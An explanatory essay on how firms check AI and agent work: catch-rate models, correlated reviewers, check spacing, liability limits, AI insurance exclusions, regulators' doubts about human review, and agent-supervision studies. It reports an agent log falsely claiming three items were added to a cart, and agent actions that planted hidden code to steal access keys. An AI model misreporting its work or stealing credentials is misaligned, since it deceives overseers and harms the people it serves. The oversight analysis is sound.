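Let s be the AI's chance of getting the whole chain right and c the catch rate. If the check never rejects good work, an attempt passes either because it is right or because it is wrong and the person misses the fault:

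chance of passing = s + (1 − s) × (1 − c)

The expected time is t divided by this chance. The accepted-defect rate, meaning the share of accepted outputs that are still faulty, is

accepted-defect rate = (1 − s) × (1 − c) ÷ chance of passing

Suppose checks catch 90% of faulty work and people make no mistakes on their own steps. The AI gets the three-step chain right in 25.65% of attempts, and another 7.4% are wrong but pass the check. With AI on all three steps, the work takes about 12.1 units, and about 22% of what the firm accepts is faulty. With people on the first two steps and AI on the third, the work takes 35.4 units, and about 1% of what the firm accepts is faulty.

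A person who catches 90% of faults still lets through more faulty work than that rate suggests, because about three in four attempts they see are faulty and every retry is another chance for a fault to get through. A manager who measured only time would conclude that this person was more efficient than a perfect checker, because the chain finishes sooner when the firm accepts some faulty work that it would otherwise have redone.

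| Catch rate | Time for the chain | Accepted-defect rate, chain | Accepted-defect rate, people on first two steps | Cost of a defect above which people on first two steps are cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 15.6 | 0% | 0% | Never |
| 99% | 15.2 | 2.8% | 0.1% | About 750 |
| 90% | 12.1 | 22% | 1.1% | About 109 |
| 50% | 6.4 | 59% | 5.3% | About 54 |

At a 90% catch rate, the chain is no longer worth using once an accepted defect costs the firm more than about 109 units, roughly three times the cost of doing the work the slower way. Above about 328 units, the firm's best option is to have people do all three steps. These costs are averages that include rare disasters. If one defect in 10,000 costs a million units, that alone adds 100 units to the average.

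The threshold depends on how often people make mistakes. If their work on the first two steps contains a fault in 10% of cases, and the final check catches none of these faults, the chain remains cheaper until a defect costs about 203 units.

Assuming a single catch rate for the whole chain probably overstates how well the final check works, however. Someone reading a report can spot a muddled paragraph more easily than a wrong number in the data behind it. If the final check catches 90% of the faults that arise in the last step but only half of the cases where an earlier step went wrong, the chain's accepted-defect rate rises to 58%. Catch rates will differ between kinds of work, and researchers have to measure them, as they have in medical imaging.

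### Two checks with the same blind spots

A second check helps less when it fails for the same reasons as the first. Two people who each miss 10% of faults will both miss 1% of faults if their misses are independent, and 10% if they miss the same ones. In between, the share that both miss is 1% plus 9% times the correlation between their misses, so a correlation of 0.5 gives 5.5%. The share can also fall below 1% if one person is good at catching what the other overlooks.

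In the three-step chain, suppose a second person checks whatever the first accepts, which takes another 4 units of time per check. If the two people miss defects independently, the accepted-defect rate falls from 22% to 2.8%, and the total time rises from 12.1 to 20.2 units. If they miss the same defects, the rate stays at 22% and the total time rises to 16.1 units, though the firm's records would still show two approvals, as in the first case.

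Repeated answers from the same AI model can be strongly correlated. Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, uses a standard formula for how much information W attempts provide when the correlation between their outcomes is ρ:

equivalent number of independent attempts = W ÷ (1 + (W − 1) × ρ)

If a model's attempts have a correlation of 0.2, even an unlimited number of them can estimate its success rate no more precisely than five independent attempts. In an experiment on grade-school math problems, the correlation between a language model's attempts was about 0.49, and 16 attempts were equivalent to only 2.2 independent ones. Estimating a success rate isn't the same as finding faults, but if a model's reviews are as alike as its answers, asking it to review the same work several times will add little.

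A firm can make its checks less alike by giving the checkers different evidence. One data scientist might read the draft report while another reruns part of the analysis from the original data. If both instead read the same AI-written summary, a mistake in it could mislead both, much as one bending joint could unseat both of Challenger's O-rings.

### How far apart to put the checks

A firm that checks only the end of a chain also has trouble learning where its faults come from. It may know that 74% of attempts fail without knowing that the second step causes most of the failures. Emadi studies the problem of tracing a bad result to the step that caused it. Later steps tend to hide the evidence. Polishing a metal part, for example, can make it hard to tell whether an earlier stage was done well.

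Suppose each later step preserves a share η of the information that distinguishes a good step from a bad one. The number of finished results needed to trace a fault across d later steps is then proportional to 1 ÷ η^d. If η is 0.9, a fault 20 steps from the nearest check takes about five times as many results to trace as one five steps away. In Emadi's example of a 50-stage semiconductor process, tests on 10,000 finished wafers can trace faults back about 72 stages if η is 0.90, enough to cover the whole process, but only about 47 if η is 0.85.

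Emadi proves that when every step blurs the evidence equally, evenly spaced checks are best for the step that is hardest to trace. With m intermediate checks over H steps, the longest gap can't be shorter than H ÷ (m + 1), rounded up, and even spacing achieves that. When some steps blur the evidence more than others, it is best to place each check as far along as the available data allow, which puts checks closer together where information disappears fastest.

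Emadi tested even spacing in a simulation with 20 steps and three intermediate checks. The worst error in tracing a fault was 0.41 with checks after steps 5, 10 and 15, 0.69 with a random arrangement, and 0.77 with the checks bunched near either end. The simulation used the theorem's assumptions, so it illustrates the result but doesn't show that real workflows behave this way.

Spacing checks evenly is a sensible way to find out which steps go wrong, but it can be poor at preventing damage. The theorem treats every step as equally important. If the sixth step sends a large payment that nobody can recover, a check after the tenth may help the firm find the mistake, but only a check before the sixth can stop the payment.

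In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) consider a user who wants an AI agent to finish a task correctly in the least time. They first watched eight people supervise commercial agents on five tasks. When a final result looked wrong, people usually reviewed the steps from the beginning until they found the first mistake, told the agent how to correct it, and waited while it redid the rest.

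The model calculates the expected time for each possible gap between checks. A short gap means more interruptions, while a long one means more steps to search and redo after a mistake. The model works backwards from the end of the task to find the set of checks with the lowest expected time. In one example with five steps, the first two succeed 70% of the time and the others 85% to 90%. Of the steps after the first, the fastest plan checks all but the fourth.

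Checks are easier to justify here than in the chaining model because a correction doesn't restart the whole chain. The agent never has to repeat anything that came before a step the user has confirmed.

Zhou and colleagues then compared their schedule with a single check at the end, in an experiment where 48 people supervised simulated agents in shopping, image editing and a cooking game. The schedule reduced the average time from 265 to 229 seconds, or 13.54%, and 81% of participants preferred it. Most of the gain came from tasks with early mistakes, which people finished about 29% faster. They were about 2% faster when the mistake came in the middle, and the extra checks made them 4.5% slower when it came late.

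The saving is probably smaller in ordinary use. The researchers planted a mistake in every pair of trials they compared, but an agent with the success rates they assumed would finish about a third of its tasks without a mistake. Extra checks on those tasks only take time. Their model also assumes that a step is correct once a user has confirmed it, but in their earlier observations people missed an existing mistake in 5 of 40 trials.

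The model also measures losses only in time, so a wrong item in a shopping cart and a deleted file count the same if they take equally long to redo. Zhou and colleagues recognize this and suggest that future systems could require a check before high-stakes actions, however reliable the agent is.

### When a computer can check every step

All of these trade-offs arise because human checking is slow and unreliable. In formal mathematics, a computer can do the checking instead. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He found it with Claude, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, describes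 the proof as 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check whether each step follows from the ones before. The communities certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checks. Michael Rubinstein, an outside mathematician, also confirmed the result with computer checks in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

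No group of people could have checked the lines so quickly. One person reading a line every ten seconds, for 2,000 hours a year, would need more than 23 years. A very low error rate would not have been enough either. If each line had an independent one-in-a-million chance of being wrong, the chance that all 17 million were right would be about one in 24 million.

This is close to what the chaining model assumes. The check catches nearly every faulty step, and a rejected attempt harms nobody, so the AI can keep trying. Checking the whole proof takes hardly any human time, so there is little reason to put a person in the middle of even a long chain. The computer also doesn't share the blind spots of the model that wrote the proof, because it applies fixed rules rather than judging whether an argument sounds convincing.

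People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis, because a computer would accept a valid proof of the wrong statement. But the statement is far shorter than the proof, and mathematicians had agreed on its meaning long before Claude existed. People also have to trust the checking software, which is one reason to run several independent checks.

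Few jobs define a correct result exactly enough for software to check it fully. Software could confirm that every line of an engineer's load calculation for a balcony follows from the stated weights, but it could not discover that those weights leave out a hot tub the client plans to put there.

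## Why a firm may leave the largest losses unchecked

If an overlooked hot tub brings down a balcony, the design firm may not be able to pay for all the damage. That possibility affects how much the firm will spend on finding the mistake first. A check is profitable when

reduction in the chance of a loss × borne loss > cost of the check

The borne loss is the part of a loss that the firm pays, through liability, lost business or repair. The check is worthwhile for society if it passes the same rule with the total loss, which includes harm to customers and bystanders, in place of the borne loss.

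Suppose a $100 check reduces the chance of a $10 billion accident by one in a million. The check is worth $10,000 to society. A firm that can lose only $50 million gains $50 from it on average, so it skips the check. The check would pay only if the firm could lose more than $100 million.

The same limit affects which task a person does. In the earlier balcony example, a collapse did $10 million of damage, and the engineer should have calculated the loads rather than dealt with the client. But if the firm can lose only $1 million, its average loss from collapses is $500 per commission instead of $5,000. It then makes $8,050 per commission if the engineer deals with the client and $5,400 if the engineer calculates the loads. The firm has the engineer calculate the loads only if it would lose more than $6.3 million in a collapse.

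### Firms that cannot pay for the damage

Lawyers call a party "judgment proof" if it can't pay what a court orders. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analysed how this affects behavior before an accident. Someone with $30,000 treats a possible liability of $100,000 as if it were $30,000, because that is all they can lose. The difference grows with the size of the accident, as it does for the firm with $50 million:

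| Total loss | Share the firm bears | Value to society of reducing the chance by one in a million | Value to the firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 100% | $10 | $10 |
| $50 million | 100% | $50 | $50 |
| $1 billion | 5% | $1,000 | $50 |
| $10 billion | 0.5% | $10,000 | $50 |

Once the loss exceeds $50 million, a larger loss doesn't increase what the firm will pay to prevent the accident. Suppose a different $100 check reduces the chance of a $50 million accident by three in a million. The firm buys this check because it is worth $150 to the firm. An auditor who counted checks might then think the firm was careful, even though it still skips the check against the $10 billion accident.

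Shavell's model covers the amount of care as well as single checks. If x is the cost of care and p(x) is the chance of an accident, the best level of care for society minimises x + p(x) × total loss. A firm that considers only averages and has assets smaller than the loss minimises x + p(x) × assets. Suppose the yearly chance of the $10 billion accident is $100 divided by the firm's yearly spending on checks, so doubling the spending halves the chance. The best amount for society is then $1 million a year, which leaves a chance of one in 10,000. The firm with $50 million in assets spends about $71,000 a year, which leaves a chance of about one in 700.

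Limited assets also lead firms into activities they should avoid. In Shavell's example, an electric utility with $100 million in assets builds a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses.

These results assume strict liability, under which a firm pays for any accident it causes. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took less care than the law requires, which can give even a poor firm a strong reason to check. Suppose the chance of the accident is three in a million without the check and two in a million with it. Under strict liability, the check is worth $50 to the firm, as before. If courts treat skipping the check as negligent, a firm that skips it pays $150 on average and a firm that runs it pays no damages, so the $100 check is profitable. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* (MacMinn, 2002) qualifies Shavell's comparison of the two rules, which depends on whether care costs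 money or only effort.

The negligence rule also requires a court to know whether the firm took proper care. Records can show that someone approved an AI's output, but it is harder to prove how closely they read it. A firm may therefore get more protection from lawsuits per dollar spent on approvals than on careful reading.

### When doing the work gets cheaper than checking it

AI could make unchecked risks more common even if firms' assets and the law stay the same. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, model an economy in which the cost of automating tasks falls quickly while the cost of verifying the results falls slowly, if at all. They rank tasks from 0 (easiest to automate) to 1 (hardest) and define two costs:

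cost to automate = difficulty ÷ K

cost to verify = wage × feedback time ÷ experience

K combines computing power with the recorded knowledge that AI can use. Feedback time is how long it takes for events to show whether the work was right. It may be milliseconds for an error in code and years for an investment in a start-up. Experienced people can judge the work sooner, which reduces the cost.

AI takes over a task when automating it costs less than the wage. A person can affordably check the result only if verification costs less than a budget, B, which is the most anyone will pay for safety on that task. Rearranging the second formula, a check is affordable when

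feedback time < B × experience ÷ wage

As K grows, AI eventually becomes cheaper than people at every task. The cost of verification does not change with K, so more and more tasks become cheap to automate but remain too expensive to check. Catalini and colleagues call these tasks the "Runaway Risk Zone". They argue that a firm can rationally use AI there without a check, because verification would cost the firm more than its share of the loss if the AI fails, and other people bear the rest of that loss.

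For example, suppose AI saves a firm $500 on a task but brings a one-in-a-million chance of the $10 billion accident. The average harm is $10,000, but the firm can lose only its $50 million, so its own average loss is $50. It therefore gains an average of $450 by automating, for the same reason that Shavell's utility builds its plant.

Liability enters the model through B. When a firm has to pay for more of the harm, it will pay more for checks, and Catalini and colleagues prove that a higher B never reduces the share of tasks that people can affordably verify. Their other results also follow from the model, but some of them depend heavily on what it assumes:

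| Result | Main assumptions behind it |
|---|---|
| AI becomes cheaper than people at every task | K grows without limit, while wages stay fixed |
| Firms use AI on tasks that nobody can affordably check | Firms automate whenever AI costs less than the wage, whether or not anyone can check it |
| Automating junior work makes checking more expensive | AI reduces the practice people get, and nothing replaces it |
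| More liability brings more work under human checks | Liability raises B, and experience and feedback time stay the same |

The second result matters most here, and the core model mostly assumes it. A firm that expected to pay for a disaster could leave the task to a person, at least until checking became cheaper. In the model, the firm automates anyway. Whether real firms do so depends on their borne losses, which the core model doesn't calculate because it takes B as given.

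The verification formula probably also overstates the cost of some checks. A balcony with a wrong load calculation might stand for 20 years, but a second engineer can find the error in an hour. Catalini and colleagues count all 20 years because the person who approved the design remains responsible throughout. This makes more sense for a start-up investment, where even an expert may have to wait for the outcome, than for a calculation that someone can redo.

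### Where future checkers learn the work

Checking takes experience, and people gain much of it by doing the junior work that AI is good at. Catalini and colleagues call the resulting problem the "Missing Junior Loop". In the simpler version of their model, experience grows with practice and fades at a constant rate:

yearly change in experience = real work + simulated practice − (fading rate × experience)

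Experience levels off when people gain it as fast as they lose it, which happens at total practice divided by the rate at which experience fades. If people spend half their time on work that builds experience, and experience fades by 5% a year, it levels off at 0.5 ÷ 0.05, or 10. If AI then reduces that work to a tenth of their time, experience eventually falls to 2, and each check costs five times as much at the same wage.

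However, experience falls by only 4% in the first year and takes about 20 years to halve. A firm that cut its junior staff would save money immediately and might not notice the effect on its checks for years. Firms also have less reason to train people who can take their skills to a competitor, so the shortage could develop even if every firm expected it.

Experts who check AI may also speed up their own replacement, because their corrections become training data. The paper calls this the "Codifier's Curse", but leaves it out of the core model's equations.

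The idea that people learn by doing is well established. Catalini and colleagues cite a study of robotic surgery by Beane in which trainees had to find unofficial ways to practise. The evidence that AI is already reducing junior work is less settled. They cite a 2025 study by Brynjolfsson and co-authors, which found a 16% relative fall in employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI. The fall was mainly where people use AI to replace work rather than assist with it. In August 2026, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen put these workers' employment 19% below that of their peers, in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*. Neither figure measures whether workers have become worse at checking.

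Simulated practice could make up the shortfall in experience. In the example, people would have to spend another 40% of their time on it to keep experience at 10. That figure holds if an hour of simulation teaches as much as an hour of real work, which the fuller version of the model doesn't assume.

### Reputation, contracts and insurance

A firm usually has more to lose than its current assets. If the firm with $50 million also expects future profits worth $100 million, and the accident would destroy them, its borne loss is $150 million and the $100 check becomes profitable. Reputation can therefore protect against some very large accidents, but only if customers find out who was at fault. The firm also can't lose more than its assets and future profits, so it would skip a $200 check even though the benefit to society would be many times the cost.

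Contracts can move a loss to someone with more money. A hospital could require the company that sells it an AI system to pay for certain errors, or refuse to buy the system unless a person checks its output. Shavell notes that making another party liable, such as a parent company, reduces risk when that party has assets and can control the injurer's conduct. Contracts help bystanders less because bystanders have no say in the terms. It may also be unclear who will take the blame. In *Who gets blamed when AI goes wrong?*, Gaetano (2026) reports that different studies point to the chief technology officer, the vendor and the board.

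Insurance is the most direct way to make a small firm take account of a large loss, because the premium can reflect harm the firm could never pay for. The firm may not want to buy it for the same reason. If the chance of the accident is three in a million, a fair premium for full cover is $30,000, but the firm's own average loss is only $150. Nearly all of the premium would pay for harm that would otherwise fall on other people.

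A law could require the firm to buy full cover. If the insurer can see whether the firm runs the check, it can lower the premium by $10,000 when the firm does, and the firm will spend the $100. If the insurer can't see this, the premium is the same either way and the firm gains nothing from the check, so compulsory insurance makes safety worse than no insurance would. Shavell illustrates the difference with safety devices, which an insurer can inspect, and the training of a nuclear plant's operators, which may be hard to assess. Human review of AI seems closer to the second case. An insurer can confirm that a reviewer exists, but to learn the catch rate it would have to test the reviewer, for instance with planted errors.

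A law could instead require firms to hold a minimum level of assets. Shavell (2005) argues in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* that this can improve decisions about risk but may also keep out firms that ought to be allowed to operate. For example, a firm might be able to pay for the average harm from a chemical plant but not for the worst accident.

### How insurers have treated AI

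Many older liability policies don't mention AI, so they may cover the harm it causes. Insurers call this "silent" cover, and they began to end it in 2025 and 2026. Some have added explicit cover, but exclusions are more common, according to the law firm Fenwick. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in commercial general liability policies.

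Insurance Journal (2026) describes three such exclusions. The broadest excludes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising from generative AI. Another excludes only personal and advertising injury, and the third excludes injury and damage from products and completed work. In 2025 the insurer Berkley went further with an "absolute" exclusion for policies covering directors, professional errors and fiduciaries. It applies to almost any use of AI, and also to one kind of failed check, where a policyholder doesn't notice that someone else's content came from AI.

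The number of firms that have lost cover is less clear. In July 2026, a Verisk executive who helped write the ISO exclusions told Insurance Journal that he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them. In September, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) described a divided market in which most insurers' wording still didn't mention AI. By November, exclusions were spreading through general liability and professional policies, according to *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026). Erin Kenneally, interviewed in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026), believes insurers are removing AI cover from policies faster than they are adding it, though her company sells evidence for pricing AI risk and would benefit if insurers priced that risk instead of excluding it.

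A firm with an exclusion in one policy may still be covered by another. If a logistics platform fails, for example, cyber or property insurance might pay for the interruption to business, according to the law firm Jones Day (2026). John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned that a broad AI exclusion could cause "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026).

Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, told Insurance Journal that some insurers might cover the risk for an additional premium, partly because broad exclusions could drive customers away. Insurers have little experience of rare accidents to base that price on. AI-related lawsuits rose by 978% between 2021 and 2025, according to a study by the broker Gallagher, but McMullin says most AI litigation so far has concerned issues such as intellectual property, privacy and discrimination.

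An exclusion could make firms more careful about medium-sized losses. If the firm with $50 million causes $20 million of damage, it now pays the full amount instead of passing it to an insurer. In the $10 billion accident, the firm bears $50 million of the loss with or without the exclusion. But with the exclusion, the victims can no longer collect from the insurer, and the insurer has no reason to ask how the firm checks its AI.

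### Regulators' doubts about human review

A regulator can require a precaution even if the firm couldn't pay for the accident that the precaution prevents. But Shavell points out that the regulator has to know which precautions work, and that a firm that follows the rules still doesn't pay for the harm that remains, so it may take on too much risky activity. Human review of AI output is an obvious precaution to require, and some laws require it, but financial regulators have begun to doubt how much it protects.

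In May, Alexander (2026) reported in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that monitors the financial system, considered overall accountability more important than human review of individual outputs. Earlier that year, industry participants had told the Bank that human review was breaking down as AI spread through regulated firms, according to Jakubowski (2026) in *BoE told ‘human-in-the-loop’ model is breaking down*.

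The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for February give some of the reasons. The consortium's members come from banks, technology companies and other organisations, and they speak for themselves rather than for the Bank. Some thought that keeping a person in the loop would become harder as firms used AI agents in markets and not just in the back office. One expected errors to become hard to detect, so firms might need to monitor the parts of a system while it runs. Members also discussed whether AI could act too quickly for people to intervene, and whether an emergency "kill switch" might stop payments across the financial system along with the faulty AI. According to the June minutes, members observed that firms rely widely on human review, although it may not be practical everywhere. They suggested more use of wargaming, in which a firm simulates a crisis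 to see how its systems fail.

The Financial Stability Board's (FSB) draft recommendations, published that month, call for boards to set limits on AI use and for senior managers to be clearly responsible for carrying them out. The limits could include a ban on fully automated decisions in critical areas. The FSB also recommends that firms use stricter controls where more is at stake, keep testing and audit separate from the teams that build AI, and train staff to recognise automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer despite evidence that it is wrong. Human oversight remains one of the 12 recommended practices, according to Orrick's *Financial Stability Board publishes report on ‘sound’ AI practices for financial institutions* (2026), but the practices are not binding.

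The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* attributes the FSB's approach to the limits of human review at scale. AI monitoring would make checks much cheaper, but Catalini and colleagues warn that it could create false confidence if the monitor misses the same errors as the system it checks. They did not measure this effect but assumed in their model that it is large.

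Making a manager responsible for the whole process has an advantage over reviewing every output, because the manager has a reason to find out where the largest losses could occur. But managers have even less to lose than their firms. A manager with $5 million in future pay at stake would gain only $5, on average, from cutting the chance of disaster by one in a million. Accountability is stronger if supervisors inspect a firm's controls and penalise failures before an accident happens. If they inspect one check in five and fine the firm $1,000 for each skipped check they find, skipping a $100 check costs the firm $200 on average, however little it could pay after a disaster.

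## AI agents across industries: which actions people supervise

Businesses and developers use AI agents to install updates on live websites, trade cryptocurrency and look up patients' medical records. An error in any of these can cost far more than the work is worth. The economic models differ on where people will stay involved. If firms keep people on the tasks where they most outperform machines, people should be most involved in complex tasks. If firms save on checks by giving AI several steps in a row, long and complex tasks should have the fewest checks per step. If firms respond to the losses they bear, people should watch the actions that could cost the firm most.

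### A million agent actions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on a random sample of 998,481 tool calls by agents customers had built on Claude. A tool call is a single action, such as running code or sending a message. Privacy rules kept the researchers from reading the calls, so Claude rated each one from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy. A risk score of 1 means the action would do no harm if it went wrong, and 10 means it could cause substantial harm. Autonomy is low when the agent follows explicit instructions and high when it operates independently. The researchers then grouped similar actions and averaged the scores in each group.

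| Kind of action | Average risk | Average autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Moving sodium and other reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Installing bug fixes on live web applications | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 2.2 | 7.7 |
| Sending meeting reminders | 1.7 | 7.6 |

The scores are useful for comparing actions but mean little on their own. Some of the actions may also be simulated. Several of the riskiest groups look like security tests, including one in which agents planted hidden code to steal access keys.

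About 80% of the calls came from agents that appeared to have some safeguard, such as limited permissions or a requirement for approval. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls, and only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer. When the researchers checked samples by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it classified a call as having nobody involved, but it sometimes classified a person as involved when there was none, so the true share is probably below 73%. A person counted as involved may also have given instructions without examining what the agent did.

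These totals don't show whether people supervise the actions that matter most. Nobody was involved in about 270,000 of the calls, and about 8,000 calls were irreversible. The totals would be the same whether people supervised all of the irreversible calls or none of them.

### Why people are less involved in complex tasks

In the same data, people were involved less often when tasks were more complex. A person was involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing one line of code, and 67% of calls on the most complex, such as writing a compiler or searching for unknown security flaws.

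The sample can't test the theory that people stay where they most outperform machines, though the pattern appears to contradict it. The sample contains only actions that someone had already given to AI. If a firm keeps its hardest work entirely for its staff, that work produces no tool calls and is missing from the data. The pattern fits the chaining model, in which people check long runs of AI work less often.

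One explanation for why complex work gets less supervision is that approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. Someone who examines three actions in every task sees 60% of a task with five actions but 6% of a task with fifty.

Another, more reassuring explanation from Anthropic is that experienced users supervise differently. The evidence comes from Claude Code, the company's programming agent, where researchers can follow whole sessions. People who had used it fewer than 50 times let it act without any approvals in roughly 20% of sessions, and this rose to over 40% by their 750th session. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (the stretches of work between the agent starting and stopping), compared with 5% for people who had used it around ten times. They seem to approve fewer actions in advance and instead intervene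 when something looks wrong. If experienced users also bring the more complex tasks, this could explain part of the gap between 87% and 67%.

Part of the change may come from settings, because Claude Code asks for approval of every action until the user turns this off. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder work. Users don't always interrupt to fix an error. Only 32% of interruptions in a sample of 500,000 were to supply missing technical context or corrections, while 17% were because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. If those shares hold for experienced users, they stop the agent to correct or inform it in about 3% of turns, but nobody knows how often they should.

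Claude Code also stops on its own to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, it did this more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. These questions bring a person back to the work when the agent is unsure, but they don't catch the mistakes it makes confidently, which most need a human check.

These findings cover one provider's customers in late 2025 and early 2026. Nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, where people can run the code to see whether it works. Customer service, sales and finance each made up no more than a few percent. Anthropic leaves open whether other fields will adopt agents the same way, since output in law, medicine or finance may take much more effort to check, and trust could grow more slowly as a result. Anthropic also analyzed each call separately, so the study can't show whether someone reviewed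 the finished work later.

### Actions that firms cannot take back

Average risk scores are a poor guide to tail losses. Cryptocurrency trading has an average risk score of 2.2, lower than that for looking up a medical record. A group of trades would have that average if one in 40 scored 10 and the rest scored 2. Because the scale stops at 10, a harmful action and one that does a million times more harm can both score 10. The O-ring function has a similar limit, since it can't represent a loss larger than the product.

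Whether an action can be undone is more informative, but it isn't the same as how dangerous the action is. A firm can't unsend an email to a customer, but most mistaken emails do little harm. It can withdraw a faulty software update, but perhaps only after the update has reached every customer. The largest losses are likely to come from actions that are hard to undo and have wide effects, and a check on these has to come before the action.

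Public descriptions of agents rarely show where those checks are. In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) examined 46 research papers and 17 other documents, such as technical guides and governance frameworks. Of these 63 documents, 40 clearly described how the agent's access to tools worked, and 37 what records it left. Only 6 made clear where a person or a rule could stop the agent, 4 whether the validator was independent of the agent, and 2 how to recover from a bad action. They chose documents that were unusually detailed about how agents run, so a broader sample might be less clear. But firms may have controls that they don't describe publicly, and the audit can't show how many do.

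Companies do say they consider reversibility. Gillespie (2026), in *45% of execs limit human AI oversight to high-stakes work*, reports a survey of 518 US executives by Zapier, which sells tools for approving AI actions. About 52% said their company requires human approval based on whether an action can be undone, 49% based on its dollar value or business impact, and 66% based on regulation. One would expect regulation to rank above the other two if firms respond mainly to losses they will bear, such as regulators' fines. But regulators also tend to require approval for dangerous actions, so the three criteria will often apply to the same actions.

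### How much AI work firms say they review

Surveys give a broader picture than one provider's records, but they rely on self-reports. McKinsey's *The state of AI* asked organisations in 2024 how much AI-generated content their employees check before using it. Zapier's survey asked about approval of AI actions. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, describes a survey by the technology news site VentureBeat that asked whether agents may change live systems without human review after passing automated tests. Resume Now, which sells an AI résumé builder, surveyed workers themselves, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *AI Slop Survey* (2026).

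| Survey | Who answered | What they reported |
|---|---|---|
| McKinsey, July 2024 | 1,491 people in 101 nations | 27% of organisations using generative AI review all its content, and a similar share review a fifth or less |
| Zapier, July 2026 (Gillespie) | 518 US executives at companies with an AI policy | 26% approve every action they feasibly can, 29% approve most, 30% only high-stakes ones, 15% none |
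| VentureBeat, August 2026 (Plumb) | 140 readers and panel members | Among those using autonomous agents, 32% allow some unreviewed changes, 24% are building towards it, 42% expect to keep human review |
| Resume Now, published April 2026 (CPA Practice Advisor) | 1,012 employed US adults | 35% review AI output rarely or only occasionally |

The surveys used different questions and respondents, so they can't show a trend, but wide differences between firms appear in all of them. In both the McKinsey and Zapier results, about a quarter of organisations try to check everything, and a substantial group checks little or nothing.

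Respondents in business, legal and other professional services were much more likely than others to tell McKinsey that their organisation reviews all AI output. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), the latest edition of McKinsey's survey, found, however, that technology companies reported the widest use of agents. Among organisations with at least $1 billion in revenue, the share using agents at scale in at least one part of the business rose from 27% to 40% in a year, while it stayed at 22% among smaller organisations.

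Some firms may be becoming more cautious. In VentureBeat's surveys, the share of organisations with autonomous agents that allowed unreviewed changes to live systems, or were building towards them, fell from 75% in July to 56% in August. The share expecting to keep human approval rose from 20% to 42%. A change this large in one month may reflect who answered, as Plumb notes that the two groups were separate and self-selected. A different mix of job roles doesn't explain it, though, because the share allowing or building towards unreviewed changes also fell among respondents with the final say on buying AI, from 88% to 61%.

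Firms have some reason for caution. Among respondents whose organisations test agents and other AI features before release, 61% said that in the past year at least one had passed testing and then caused a failure that customers noticed. In Zapier's survey, 38% of executives said that using AI without human review had harmed their company. The most common harm was time spent on corrections, but 36% of the executives who reported harm, or about 14% of all those surveyed, cited legal, regulatory or compliance consequences.

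It is less clear that more review would have prevented these problems. Among executives whose companies had been harmed, 49% said their workplace had too much oversight of AI, compared with 9% of the others. Gillespie suggests that overloaded reviewers may approve work without checking it, or that companies that watch AI closely notice more of its failures. According to the article, companies that approve every feasible action also get no better output than those that step in only when stakes are high, but it includes no figures on output quality.

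Company policy may also overstate how much supervision happens in practice. In a separate Zapier survey of 548 US executives, nearly four in five believed employees were getting around the company's AI rules to work faster. In a survey of 3,600 decision-makers, over half said their AI could act on its own, and 87% saw a gap in how their organisation approves and controls it (Pogorelec, 2026, *87% say their AI controls need to work better*).

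### What supervisors catch

Even when a person reviews an agent's work, the protection depends on the share of its errors that person catches. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three small studies of people supervising a web-browsing agent that shows its plan, a description of each action, and screenshots.

In one study, 12 employees of a large technology company gave an AI agent three tasks and could correct it at any point. Among attempts that did not run out of time or hit technical faults, the person and agent together got one of nine pizza orders wrong, five of ten recipe lists, and ten of twelve calculations of what a family would save with annual aquarium passes. In the failed pizza order, the agent wrote in its log that it had added three items to the cart. The participant believed this, but the cart contained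 only two.

Another 12 people tried three ways of summarising the agent's work. They found the fewest errors with a flowchart of its process and the most with a summary built around the task's requirements. The researchers used these results to design a display that lists the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, and tested it with 12 participants.

The new display helped people find errors 0.65 standard deviations faster. Accuracy improved by 0.18 standard deviations, which the researchers do not consider meaningful. But when participants missed an error, they were 0.85 standard deviations more confident that the agent was right. People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent had followed a reasonable process.

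With only 12 people, the study could easily have missed a moderate improvement in accuracy. If the result holds in larger groups, better displays could lead firms to give AI more work, because faster checks make it cheaper to use. If reviewers still catch the same share of errors, more faulty work will get through, and the reviewers who approved it will be more confident that it was right.

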